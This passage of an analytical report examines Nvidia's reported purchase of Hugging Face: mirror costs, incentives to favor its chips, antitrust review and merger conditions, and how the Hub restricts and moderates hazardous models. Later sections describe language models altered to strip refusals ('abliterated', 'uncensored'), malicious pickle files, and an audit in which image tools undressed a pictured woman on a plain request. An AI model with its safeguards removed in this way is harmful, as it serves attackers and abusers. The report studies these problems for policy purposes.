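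| Peer-to-peer sharing | No fixed limit | Anyone with the right software | Search, permission checks and a guarantee that copies stay online |

ModelScope is the closest substitute, but Alibaba, which runs it, also makes models and chips, so anyone who left the Hub because of Nvidia's conflict of interest would find a similar one there. Google owns Kaggle and, like Amazon and Microsoft, sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips.

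Ollama, which makes it easy to run a model at home, relies on ggml, so its users would still depend on software that Nvidia's employees maintained.

Peer-to-peer sharing has no owner who could take a file down, because users download pieces of it from one another. The French lab Mistral released its first model this way in 2023 by posting a link on Twitter. It also put the model on the Hub, presumably because most developers would look for it there. Peer-to-peer sharing works better as a last-resort backup than for everyday use, because an unpopular model becomes unavailable once nobody is sharing it.

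The alternative hubs that some analysts expected in September have yet to appear, and as of early December 2026, AMD, Intel and the big cloud companies don't seem to have announced any. Some smaller firms are preparing privately. One of them, noze, now includes an internal mirror in what it delivers to clients, and advises companies to keep local copies of the models they rely on, fix the exact version they use, and verify that the files haven't changed.

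### What a copy of the Hub would cost

Hugging Face said in October 2025 that it stored more than 77 petabytes, or 77,000 terabytes, in 6 million repositories. That is about 13 gigabytes per repository. The storage bill can be estimated from the roughly $20 per terabyte per month that large cloud companies charge for storage that users can reach immediately. The second column below covers the 1.5 percent of model repositories that receive nearly all the downloads, assuming they are average in size.

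| | Whole Hub | Most used 1.5% of models |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 6 million | 44,000 |
| Data | 77,000 terabytes | 570 terabytes |
| Storage cost per year | $18.5 million | $137,000 |
| Time to copy at 10 gigabits per second | About two years | About five days |

These are rough figures. If popular models are ten times larger than average, the smaller mirror would cost about $1.4 million a year and take almost two months to copy. The storage total is also more than a year old, and the Hub has grown quickly. The number of datasets rose from 711,000 to one million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research. But around half of the 6 million repositories were private, so outsiders could not copy them.

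Sending the files to users could cost more than storing them. A million full downloads of a 16-gigabyte model total 16,000 terabytes, which would cost $800,000 at $50 per terabyte, a typical cloud price for large volumes. A mirror could save money by sharing its most popular files peer-to-peer or by using a storage company that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic.

A large company such as AMD could easily afford even the full copy, whose storage would cost about an eighth of Hugging Face's annual revenue. A group of universities could probably afford the smaller mirror. Either would be wise to start copying before the sale closes, because the Hub's owner controls how fast outsiders may download. Hugging Face already measures some customers' traffic against an allowance, and a tighter limit could make bulk copying very slow.

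### What a copy would leave behind

A mirror would start to go out of date as soon as it was finished, because publishers would keep adding models to the Hub. The mirror's operator would have to either keep copying them, which requires Nvidia's cooperation, or persuade publishers to upload everything twice. Uploading twice takes little work for a lab that releases ten models a year, and many Chinese labs already publish on both ModelScope and the Hub. A hobbyist with 400 compressed models and no income from them has much less reason to do it.

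Publishers can move their files off the Hub more easily than they can move their audience. People publish there because others will find their work, and they are found largely through features that belong to the site, such as likes, discussions, search rankings and links between related models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compares popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909 and finds that they differ in documentation and platform features as well as technical ones. Good documentation may not cause popularity, since successful publishers also have more resources to write it. But whether or not it does, a mirror that copied only the weights would lose both the documentation and the platform features.

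Much of the remaining dependence on Hugging Face comes from habit. Tutorials, course notes and old code all point to the Hub, and most developers have never had a reason to switch. AI coding agents could weaken this habit, since an agent can find and replace every reference to the Hub in a company's code within minutes. They could also strengthen it, because they were trained on years of example code that downloads models from the Hub, and The AI Wire reports that they now use the Hub directly.

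The software is the only technical dependence that a rival couldn't quickly replace with money alone. A rival can rent storage in an afternoon, but it would need months to hire people who understand Transformers and llama.cpp well enough to maintain them, and the people who know them best would be working for Nvidia.

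## What economic theory predicts, and what competition authorities are asking

Kerravala argued that favoritism would cost Nvidia more than it gained. Nvidia's accounts make it possible to put rough numbers on that claim.

### Why Nvidia would want a neutral Hub

Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Open-weight models and accelerators are complements because even a free model needs a chip to run on, and a company that saves money on the model can spend it on computing. A chipmaker therefore wants models to be cheap and plentiful, preferably with many labs competing to make them. In its results for the quarter to July, Nvidia listed a "thriving open-model ecosystem" among the reasons demand was accelerating. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, expects the purchase to diversify Nvidia's business and align it with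 both closed and open platforms.

If a better Hub raised Nvidia's sales by 0.1 percent, the extra gross profit would be about $270 million a year, nearly twice Hugging Face's revenue.

This is a good argument for neutrality between models. Nvidia gains when any lab's model becomes popular, as long as people run it on Nvidia's chips. It is a much weaker argument for neutrality between chips, because Nvidia earns nothing when someone runs a model on an AMD accelerator.

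An older argument from economists associated with the University of Chicago is that a company controlling one product often gains nothing by using it to push customers toward a second, such as a chip. Customers care about the whole package, so if they end up with a worse chip, they will pay less for everything else. This assumes the company can charge what the first product is worth, but most Hub downloads are free, so selling more chips may be the easiest way for the Hub's owner to make money from it.

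### When tilting would pay

If a business that would have rented Google's TPUs follows the Hub's sample code and rents Nvidia GPUs instead, Nvidia gains a sale. Nvidia could also win users for its own Nemotron open models, which Verdict reports are also available through Amazon's cloud. It may soon have more models to favor. According to Stan, Nvidia is in talks about buying or investing further in Reflection AI, an open-model lab it already backs.

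Suppose Nvidia owned the Hub and tilted it toward its own products. Whether that paid would depend on five quantities:

- D, Nvidia's yearly chip revenue;
- m, its profit margin on that revenue;
- s, the share of D it gains by steering users to its chips;
- g, the share of D it loses because people use open models less;
- L, the yearly profit it loses on the Hub itself.

Tilting brings in s × mD and costs g × mD + L. Dividing both by mD gives the condition under which tilting pays:

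s > g + L/(mD)

The figures below are illustrative. Nvidia's total revenue stands in for chip revenue, which is reasonable because data centers accounted for 93 percent of its sales in the latest quarter. L is a deliberate overestimate, calculated by counting all of Hugging Face's revenue as profit and assuming that tilting would eliminate all of it.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
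| D | $361.7 billion | Nvidia's revenue in the four quarters to October 25, 2026 |
| m | 75% | Nvidia's approximate gross margin |
| L | $0.15 billion | Hugging Face's entire yearly revenue |
| L/(mD) | 0.055% | 0.15 ÷ (0.75 × 361.7) |

If the Hub lost every paying customer, Nvidia would make up the money with $200 million of extra chip sales, about five hours' worth at its average rate over the past year. Even if the Hub's revenue were ten times larger, the last term would be only about half a percent.

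A customer revolt could ruin an independent Hugging Face, for which $150 million is the whole business, but the same revolt would have a negligible effect on Nvidia's finances. Any restraint on Nvidia would have to come from s and g, which depend on how users react.

Users leaving Hugging Face would restrain Nvidia less than one might expect. If a developer moves to another download site but keeps using Nvidia's chips, Nvidia loses almost nothing except the chance to steer that developer, and s falls. Nvidia would lose more if the developer moved to a hub that AMD or Google had set up to favor their own chips. g rises only if people abandon open models or use fewer of them, and the replacements run on fewer Nvidia chips. Someone who switches to a closed model may still use Nvidia's hardware indirectly.

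Nvidia's incentive to tilt also depends on its share of open-model computing. In a hypothetical market where Nvidia's chips do 90 of every 100 units of that computing and rivals' chips do 10, moving a tenth of the rivals' work to Nvidia would gain it 1 unit. If tilting also shrank open-model use by 2 percent, Nvidia would lose 1.8 units, leaving it worse off. With a 60 to 40 split, the same tilt would gain Nvidia 4 units and lose it 1.2. In this example, a dominant Nvidia has good reason to stay neutral, but its incentive to tilt grows as AMD and Google catch up. Neutral behavior in the first year after closing would therefore be weak evidence of how Nvidia would behave in the fifth.

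But s includes customers Nvidia keeps as well as customers it wins. A dominant company has many customers who might leave, and a slight preference for its chips could stop some of them from trying anything else. Nvidia also depends heavily on future demand. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). However, Nvidia gains nothing from steering more customers its way in any period when it can sell every chip it can get made.

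Many of Nvidia's buyers are also beyond the Hub's influence. Of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue last quarter, $60.1 billion came from the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest clouds. They negotiate chip purchases worth billions of dollars and have their own engineers, so the Hub's default settings won't change what they buy. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, where a team is more likely to use whatever works first.

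Nobody outside Nvidia can measure s or g. But if nobody noticed the favoritism, g would be near zero and even a tiny s would make it profitable, so the theory suggests that any favoritism would be small and hard to notice.

### How an owner could tilt the Hub

**Search and trending order.** By default, the Hub sorts models by a "trending" score, which rises with recent activity such as likes. Nvidia could change the formula to favor its own Nemotron models, or feature them more often. Either change would hurt other labs more than other chipmakers, because most popular models run on several kinds of chip.

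**Default hardware and code samples.** A model's page offers a few lines of code that load the model, and many people paste them without changes. Samples often contain the word "cuda", the name of Nvidia's programming platform. AMD's version of PyTorch, the standard library for building models, accepts the same word, so those samples usually work on AMD's chips. Intel's GPUs and Google's TPUs need different code. Uploaders write many of the samples, so an investigator would have to separate the bias toward Nvidia already in the samples from any bias a new owner added.

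**Routing to inference providers.** A developer can send a request through Hugging Face to one of several inference providers, either naming the provider or letting the software choose, for example by speed or price. Some providers, such as Cerebras and SambaNova, run models on their own specialized chips, which are often the fastest, so choosing a provider can also mean choosing a chip. If the Hub's owner changed the default from the fastest provider to the most reliable one, it could shift a good deal of traffic back to Nvidia's hardware and justify the change on grounds of reliability. Routing can also be valuable in itself. Fortune reported that Stripe recently paid more than $7 billion for OpenRouter, a company that does little besides routing.

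The maintainers of Transformers could get new models working on Nvidia's chips before AMD's. Even a three-week delay matters when most of the interest in a model comes in its first month. Confidentiality is also a concern, because labs often share models with the maintainers before release. Google, for instance, publishes open models and makes TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's chips, so it might not want Nvidia employees to see its next model early.

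Nvidia could use data on downloads to gain an advantage without changing anything on the Hub. If its sales team could see that a customer had started downloading software for AMD's chips, it could offer that customer a discount or faster delivery before AMD closed the sale.

In 2024, competition officials were already concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively, according to Reuters' *Nvidia gets subpoena from US DoJ, Bloomberg News reports* (2024). Nvidia said at the time that it had not received a subpoena. The Hub's records would be very useful to a company that wanted to punish disloyal customers.

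### What the Justice Department is asking

On October 28, 2026, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking about the Hugging Face purchase. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that officials wanted to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), officials are also asking how the deal might affect Hugging Face's own competitors. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not the specific questions. Bloomberg also reported the inquiry, in a story La República published in Spanish as *El Departamento de Justicia investiga el acuerdo de Nvidia con Hugging Face* (2026).

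The questions are part of a broader investigation of Nvidia's investments, its acquisitions and the way it sells chips, which began under President Biden. According to 鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report, officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. This allegation may be the most relevant part of the investigation, because it would be a case of using a dominant product to push another, which is what critics fear Nvidia would do with the Hub.

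In 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running models, and hired Groq's top executives without buying the company. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). PYMNTS, citing the New York Times, reports that a financial penalty is possible but that officials are unlikely to try to undo the deal.

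Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which is also under review, resembles the Hugging Face deal more closely. SchedMD maintains open-source software that assigns jobs to processors in supercomputers, including machines that use other companies' chips. Nvidia promised to keep access open, but some specialists worried for much the same reasons that Hub users worry now. If the department concludes that Nvidia has kept that promise, its finding will be better evidence of how Nvidia will treat Hugging Face than any assurance from Nvidia.

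The department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's preferred term for AI. This might hint at a lenient review, or it might be the press office's standard wording.

Officials will want to hear from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, but all three have a conflict of interest because they own shares in Hugging Face and would be paid in the sale. The payout is probably too small to keep them from objecting. Investors in the 2023 funding round bought about 5 percent of the company in total, which would be worth roughly $620 million at the cash price, before allowing for shares issued since. The three chipmakers would split that with Salesforce, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and others. AMD could lose far more than its share of the payout if it lost access to customers on the Hub.

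### The legal test

Nvidia and Hugging Face operate at different levels of the same supply chain, so the purchase is what lawyers call a vertical merger. No direct competitor disappears, as one would if Nvidia bought AMD. US law forbids any merger that may substantially lessen competition, and EU law forbids one that would significantly impede it. For vertical mergers, authorities on both sides of the Atlantic mainly look for foreclosure, in three steps:

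1. Could the merged company shut rivals out or raise their costs?
2. Would doing so be profitable?
3. Would it harm competition, and not just a particular competitor?

Nvidia would probably have the ability, at least through Transformers and the Hub's default settings. The condition above is a simple version of the second step, and an authority that can demand internal documents could estimate s and g much better than an outsider can. Emails about why Nvidia wanted Hugging Face might settle the matter faster than that calculation.

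Harm to competition may be the hardest part to prove. AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with AI labs and cloud companies, and those customers don't choose chips based on what they see on the Hub. Nvidia could argue that AMD would remain a strong competitor even with a worse position on one website. The department could reply that small customers grow, and that a chip can't improve if its software support among ordinary developers is poor.

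Companies defending a vertical merger usually argue that it will lower prices, because when two companies each add a markup, merging them can remove one. Downloads from the Hub are already free, so there is little markup to remove, except perhaps on hosted inference. Nvidia's better argument is that it would spend more on the Hub than Hugging Face could afford.

The US government has a poor record in court with such cases. It lost when it tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and again in 2023 when it tried to stop Microsoft from buying Activision Blizzard. In both cases the buyer had offered rivals contracts guaranteeing access, and the judges gave weight to those offers. If the government threatened to sue, Nvidia would probably offer AMD and others similar contracts. A lawsuit doesn't look likely at the moment. In the first half of 2026, US agencies cleared or chose not to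 challenge a series of large technology and AI deals, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

The deal is large enough that the companies must notify the US government and wait 30 days before closing. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which is called a second request. No outlet seems to have reported one. In-depth US reviews often take about a year, so Nvidia appears to be assuming a fairly smooth process when it forecasts closing in the first half of 2027.

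### Who else could review the sale

Outside the United States, the deal's finances may matter as much as its effects. Most merger laws set their review thresholds by revenue, and Hugging Face's revenue is tiny despite the deal's enormous price.

The European Commission automatically reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies have large sales in the EU. Under its main test, each needs more than €250 million, and Hugging Face's worldwide sales are only about €130 million. An alternative test requires €100 million in the EU, with substantial sales in at least three member countries, and Hugging Face probably doesn't meet that test either. Euronews (2026) expected the deal to cause concern in Paris and Brussels, and noted that half of Hugging Face's employees are in Paris, but the Commission's thresholds don't take employees into account.

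The European Commission could still review the deal if a member country referred it. Germany and Austria can review some deals based on their price, and several countries can call in deals below their usual thresholds. Nvidia is challenging one such call-in, of its purchase of the software company Run:ai, at the EU's General Court, which held a hearing in March, according to MLex. A win for Nvidia would narrow one route by which the Commission could review the Hugging Face purchase.

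MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that both the US and the EU will review the deal, and that neutrality between chips will likely be the central issue. An opinion article in Brussels Report says the Commission is beginning to evaluate the deal, but no formal filing seems to have appeared as of early December.

Britain's competition authority can investigate a merger when one company already supplies at least a third of a market and has large British sales, and the other has some connection to the country. Nvidia probably meets that test for AI chips, but the authority has not announced a review. In December 2025 it revised its guidance on merger remedies and became more flexible about accepting conditions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments*.

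France separately investigated Nvidia's conduct, not this purchase. Stan wrote in October that Nvidia still faced that investigation, but Simply Wall St's *Nvidia (NVDA) Brings Robotics AI To Hugging Face As French Probe Ends* (2026) said in July that it had reportedly ended. The French authority doesn't appear to have opened a merger review either.

Hugging Face has little revenue in China because the government blocks the Hub, so the sale probably falls below the country's merger notification thresholds. But the Chinese regulator can also call in smaller deals for review, and it has investigated Nvidia before.

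### How Nvidia's earlier deals fared

The precedent that should worry Nvidia most is its failed attempt to buy Arm. Arm designs the basic architecture of the processors in nearly all smartphones and licenses it to companies that compete with one another, including Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion in September 2020 and promised to keep licensing openly, but customers did not trust it to do so. By early 2021 officials in several countries had concerns, though Nvidia told Fortune (2021) that it was confident of getting approval. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

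Arm and the Hub are both neutral suppliers to companies that compete with Nvidia. But Arm's customers had built products around designs they could not legally copy, and replacing those designs would have taken years. Anyone can copy the Transformers library and most of the public models on the Hub, so rivals could switch to an alternative, though it would be inconvenient. Authorities would probably see a weaker case against this deal than against Nvidia's attempted purchase of Arm.

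In 2020, Nvidia completed its roughly $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment that connects the chips in a data center. The European Commission cleared the purchase without conditions. China's regulator required Nvidia to sell chips and networking equipment separately and on non-discriminatory terms, keep them compatible with rivals' products, and protect confidential information that those rivals shared.

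Most of these conditions would suit the Hub, but China has since made a preliminary finding that Nvidia violated them. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report, Nvidia violated them by following US export controls, which required it to sell weaker products in China. A company can't keep a promise of equal supply if another government forbids it. The same conflict could arise over the Hub if two governments disagreed about who may download a model.

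Nvidia bought Run:ai, which made software for sharing Nvidia GPUs among many tasks, for $700 million. The deal fell below both Italian and EU merger review thresholds, but Italy called it in for review and referred it to the European Commission, as Weil explains. The Commission approved it without conditions on December 20, 2024. EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* describes Run:ai's revenue as negligible. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in its statement *European Commission* that combining the software with Nvidia's GPUs would reinforce Nvidia's dominance.

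Nvidia can cite its purchase of Run:ai to show that regulators don't always object when it buys AI software. But the Commission found that Run:ai had no strong market position and that customers had other options. It would be hard to argue that Hugging Face lacks a strong market position.

### Conditions that would fit

The table matches some possible merger conditions to the ways in which Nvidia could tilt the Hub.

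| Condition | How someone could monitor it |
|---|---|
| Rank models by rules that ignore who made them | An auditor reruns the ranking with publishers' names swapped |
| Choose default providers by published measures of speed, price and reliability | An auditor sends test requests and compares the choices with the rules |
| Review code for rivals' chips as quickly as code for Nvidia's | Anyone compares waiting times in the public development records |
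| Keep usage data and unreleased models away from Nvidia's chip and sales staff | An independent trustee inspects access logs and interviews employees |
| Let outsiders copy public repositories in bulk at a reasonable speed | A mirror operator tests the speed each month |
| Give Transformers and the download library to an independent foundation | The authority checks the foundation's board and funding |

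The rule on reviewing code is easy to check because Hugging Face develops its libraries in public. But AMD could submit sloppy code and complain about the delay, so a fair check would compare how often reviewers sent back similar changes.

Keeping data away from the sales team is more important and much harder to verify, because access logs record who opened a file but not what colleagues tell each other. A stricter version would keep the detailed records under Hugging Face's control and let Nvidia see only statistics that the Hub publishes to everyone. Nvidia's employees could still learn which models were becoming popular, but rivals such as AMD would have the same information.

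Rules about defaults would also need regular revision. A measure of speed that made sense in 2027 might be useless by 2029, and the company that runs the site would understand the loopholes better than the auditor. Conditions on behavior usually have this weakness because they require someone to supervise a business for years. An authority could make supervision easier by giving AMD and other affected companies a right to fast arbitration, since they would notice problems first and would be willing to pay their own lawyers.

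Moving Hugging Face's software to a foundation would require the least supervision. Meta did something similar in 2022, when it handed PyTorch to a foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation, with AMD, Google and Nvidia on the board. The new foundation would need enough money to hire its own maintainers. If they all still worked for Nvidia, the software's priorities would stay the same despite the neutral board.

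That would leave Nvidia in control of the Hub itself. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favoring their own products in rankings, even without a merger condition. But it normally applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Hub has 18 million users worldwide. Even reaching Delangue's target of 100 million might not be enough, so any European rule against Nvidia favoring its own products on the Hub would probably have to come from a merger review.

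## How hazardous models are restricted and removed

Even a neutral owner would have to decide which models to refuse. On the Hub, a publisher can limit who downloads its own model, and Hugging Face can label, hide or remove any model without the publisher's consent. Nvidia would take over Hugging Face's role, including some decisions that Hugging Face has handled badly.

### What publishers can restrict

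A publisher can make a repository public, private or gated. Only the publisher and its organization's members can see a private one. Anyone can see a gated model's page, but visitors must log in to request access to the files, as Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains.

By default, visitors get the files automatically as soon as they agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. Publishers who want more control can review each request by hand and ask about the applicant's company, country or intended use, but the process doesn't verify the answers. Publishers can also download a list of all requests, with names, email addresses and dates.

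The publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice. This stops only further downloads.

Publishers also use gates for reasons largely unrelated to safety. When Meta released Llama 2, it sent applicants to its own website first, and some publishers grant access only after applicants pay outside the Hub.

Hugging Face has a setting that lets publishers block visitors from the European Union when a model's license forbids distribution there. It works only on gated models and relies on IP addresses, so users can get around it by using a VPN to get an address in another country. To exclude people from anywhere else, a publisher has to ask applicants where they live and reject the excluded ones individually or with a script. A government that wanted to restrict models by their country of origin would have to do so through the platform instead.

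A gate can require users to accept a license before they download, which helps the publisher if it later sues. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), a publisher that makes a repository public grants every user a permanent, irrevocable license to copy, modify and distribute the contents through the Hub, although any customary license attached to the files still applies.

Hugging Face leaves decisions about access to publishers. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, one user told another that Meta's employees decide who gets Meta's models and that Hugging Face doesn't intervene in principle. The reply is unofficial but consistent with Hugging Face's documentation, according to which publishers have complete control over access.

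Gating is a weak safeguard because one approved user can republish the model without a gate. In another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to Meta's models was advised to download an ungated version from Unsloth, a company that publishes converted and compressed models. Meta's license allows redistribution on certain conditions, so the gate on the original mostly collects names and agreements. To keep a hazardous model away from unapproved users, a publisher would need a license that forbids redistribution and a platform willing to search for copies.

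The Hub could easily find exact copies of a model. It labels every large file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would miss compressed versions and other derivatives. To find those, moderators would have to compare the weights or test what the model does, and they could do neither for copies on other sites.

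### Free limits and prices

Hugging Face also limits how much people can store and how often they can request files. The storage figures below come from its *Storage limits*, and the September 2025 request limits come from its *Hub Rate limits*.

| Account | Public storage | Private storage | File requests per five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not logged in | None | None | 3,000 per IP address |
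| Free | No guaranteed amount | 100 GB | 5,000 |
| PRO (individual) | Up to 10 TB | 1 TB | 12,000 |
| Team | 12 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 1 TB per member | 20,000 per member |
| Enterprise | 200 TB, plus 1 TB per member | 1 TB per member | 50,000 per member |

Paying customers can buy more public storage for $10 to $12 per terabyte per month, and more private storage for $12 to $18.

Hugging Face's request limits are generous enough that a single free account could request every file in the 44,000 most used model repositories in under eight hours, if each held ten files. Bandwidth would therefore limit anyone building a mirror today long before the request limits did. But Hugging Face says the limits for free and anonymous users may change with "platform health", and it does not guarantee public storage for free publishers.

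### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face set out its approach to moderation in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). The policy made consent its central value, both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented. The company also said it would encourage users and publishers to settle disputes themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

The version of Hugging Face's content policy that was online in August 2026 dates from April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy bans unlawful content and any sexual content involving minors. It also bans sexual content made without consent, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. ConductAtlas also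 quotes clauses in the policy against malicious code and unauthorized access to computer systems.

One clause requires uploaders, before they publish, to reduce the risk that others could use their content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists the clause under rules for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

Most of these rules suit images and text better than models. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules, but the same image model can restore an old photograph or produce a fake nude. A language model that finds security flaws is useful both to attackers and to people defending their own systems. Moderators can judge a model by its capabilities, its publisher's stated purpose, or how people use it, and these criteria can lead to different decisions.

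Hugging Face has kept the right to act on risks that new AI developments create, even if the policy doesn't list them, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. Its terms also allow it to remove content at its sole discretion if it has "a concern", and changes to the terms take effect ten days after it posts them. In most disputes, the terms let a free user claim at most $50 from Hugging Face.

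### What happens after a report

Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains how to report a repository, and the content policy covers what follows:

1. A user clicks "Report the repository", picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describes the problem.
2. The site opens a public discussion on the repository's own page, where the publisher can reply. Hugging Face also accepts private reports.
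3. Hugging Face's staff review the report and decide what to do.
4. A publisher who disagrees can complain to the company's legal address. If that fails, it can go to an independent dispute body that EU authorities have certified, and Hugging Face has promised, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, to take part in good faith.

Public reports make it harder for Hugging Face to quietly ignore a complaint. They also draw attention to the hazardous model and may discourage victims of image abuse from reporting.

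The list of possible actions that ConductAtlas quotes ranges from a polite request to closing the account.

| Action | What changes | Can people still download the files? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the publisher for changes | Nothing, at first | Yes |
| Unrank the content | It is harder to find | Yes |
| Add a "Not for All Audiences" tag | Visitors see a warning | Yes |
| Restrict interactions | People can do less on the page | Yes |
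| Remove or disable access | The Hub stops offering the files | No |
| Suspend or close the account | The publisher can't use it | Depends on what happens to its repositories |

Labels and unranking protect people from seeing something by accident. They do little against someone who is looking for it.

Staff often start by asking for changes. In the thread *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a Space (an application on the Hub) that the company had flagged it over images in its gallery. The owner could still edit the Space, and the company would restore it once the owner removed the images or added safeguards. In another thread, no-mad warned an owner that service providers are responsible for keeping their services legal, even if they don't control what users do. The same argument could apply to Hugging Face, which provides the machines that many Spaces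 run on.

EU law requires platforms of Hugging Face's size to publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, the content they remove and how long decisions take. None of the audits and press investigations of the Hub seems to quote these figures. Without them, it is difficult to tell whether a badly handled case was typical, or whether moderation got better or worse after a change of owner. Nvidia and Hugging Face would be wise to publish detailed figures before the sale closes, so that people can compare them with later ones.

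### How past cases ended

Hugging Face faced an early test in June 2022, when the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan. He had trained an existing open model on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with much racist abuse, and had used bots running the model to post there thousands of times. Hugging Face switched off the demo on the model's page and then, within days, blocked downloads. Delangue publicly criticized the experiment. But people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

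Removing models from one site can also move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models made to depict real people. It said it would give the original uploaders some time before it removed the models, and the delay also gave users time to copy them. They organized on Discord to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that they had uploaded thousands to Hugging Face.

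Hugging Face's rules already covered many of these models. Yet by December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Their purpose was clear from their file names, without any testing. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models Transformer reported.

Pickle, an older file format for weights, can carry malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported around 100 malicious models on the Hub, including one that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. In early 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two that Hugging Face's scanner had missed, and Hugging Face removed them within a day. Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code, and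 most popular models now use it.

Protect AI, which scans the Hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had checked 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and found unsafe or suspicious files in 51,700 models. "Suspicious" covers a lot of harmless code, so few of the flagged files are likely to be attacks. Hugging Face has dealt with malicious files better than with image abuse, partly because publishers, users and the company all want those files removed.

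The hardest case is language models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the Hub, about 0.2 percent of the total, had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate such changes (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). By November, Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the others were still on the site.

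The number of tagged models is a poor measure of danger. It misses altered models whose publishers didn't label them, and it includes small models too weak to help an attacker much. Removing refusals also has ordinary uses, since models often wrongly refuse requests from novelists and security testers. Altered models are more worrying when the original model is more capable. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models were getting almost as good as the best closed ones.

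Hugging Face seems to have removed the one model because of how its publisher advertised it. A rule based on advertising is easy to enforce, but another publisher could upload the same weights with a more respectable description. A rule based on capability would be harder to evade, though Hugging Face would have to test models and decide how much hacking ability to allow. The strongest general-purpose models, including ones from reputable labs, might be the first to exceed that limit.

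### What audits have found

The most detailed recent audit of moderation on the Hub is *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. It studied how easily someone could make a fake nude of a real person with Spaces that edit or generate images.

A language model read the code of Spaces that produce images or video, drawn from the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on June 25, 2026, with up to 100 in each category. About 3 percent showed signs of checking their output for explicit content, and none checked what users asked for. The review covered only each application's own code, so a Space could still be safe if its model refused harmful requests.

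The models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces were tested on an AI-generated photograph of a woman. Seven of them undressed her in response to one plain request, with no attempt to get around safeguards. The sample is small, but it covers the tools a visitor would be most likely to find.

Their last experiment measured demand. They published image-editing Spaces that only recorded each request and returned an error message, and did not advertise them as sexual. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

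| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that were sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Sought to undress or sexualize a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Targeted a recognizable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of requests | 39 |

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, because other Spaces openly advertise sexual uses. That may be right for those Spaces, but the figure could be too high for ordinary ones. To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't record accounts or IP addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. Someone who got an error may have reworded the request repeatedly, while someone who only wanted a background removed probably went elsewhere. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Even one person trying to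 make such images of an acquaintance can do serious harm, so these uncertainties don't make the problem small.

Politicians responded to the findings within days. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online. On July 30, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter questioning what Hugging Face does to protect women and children.

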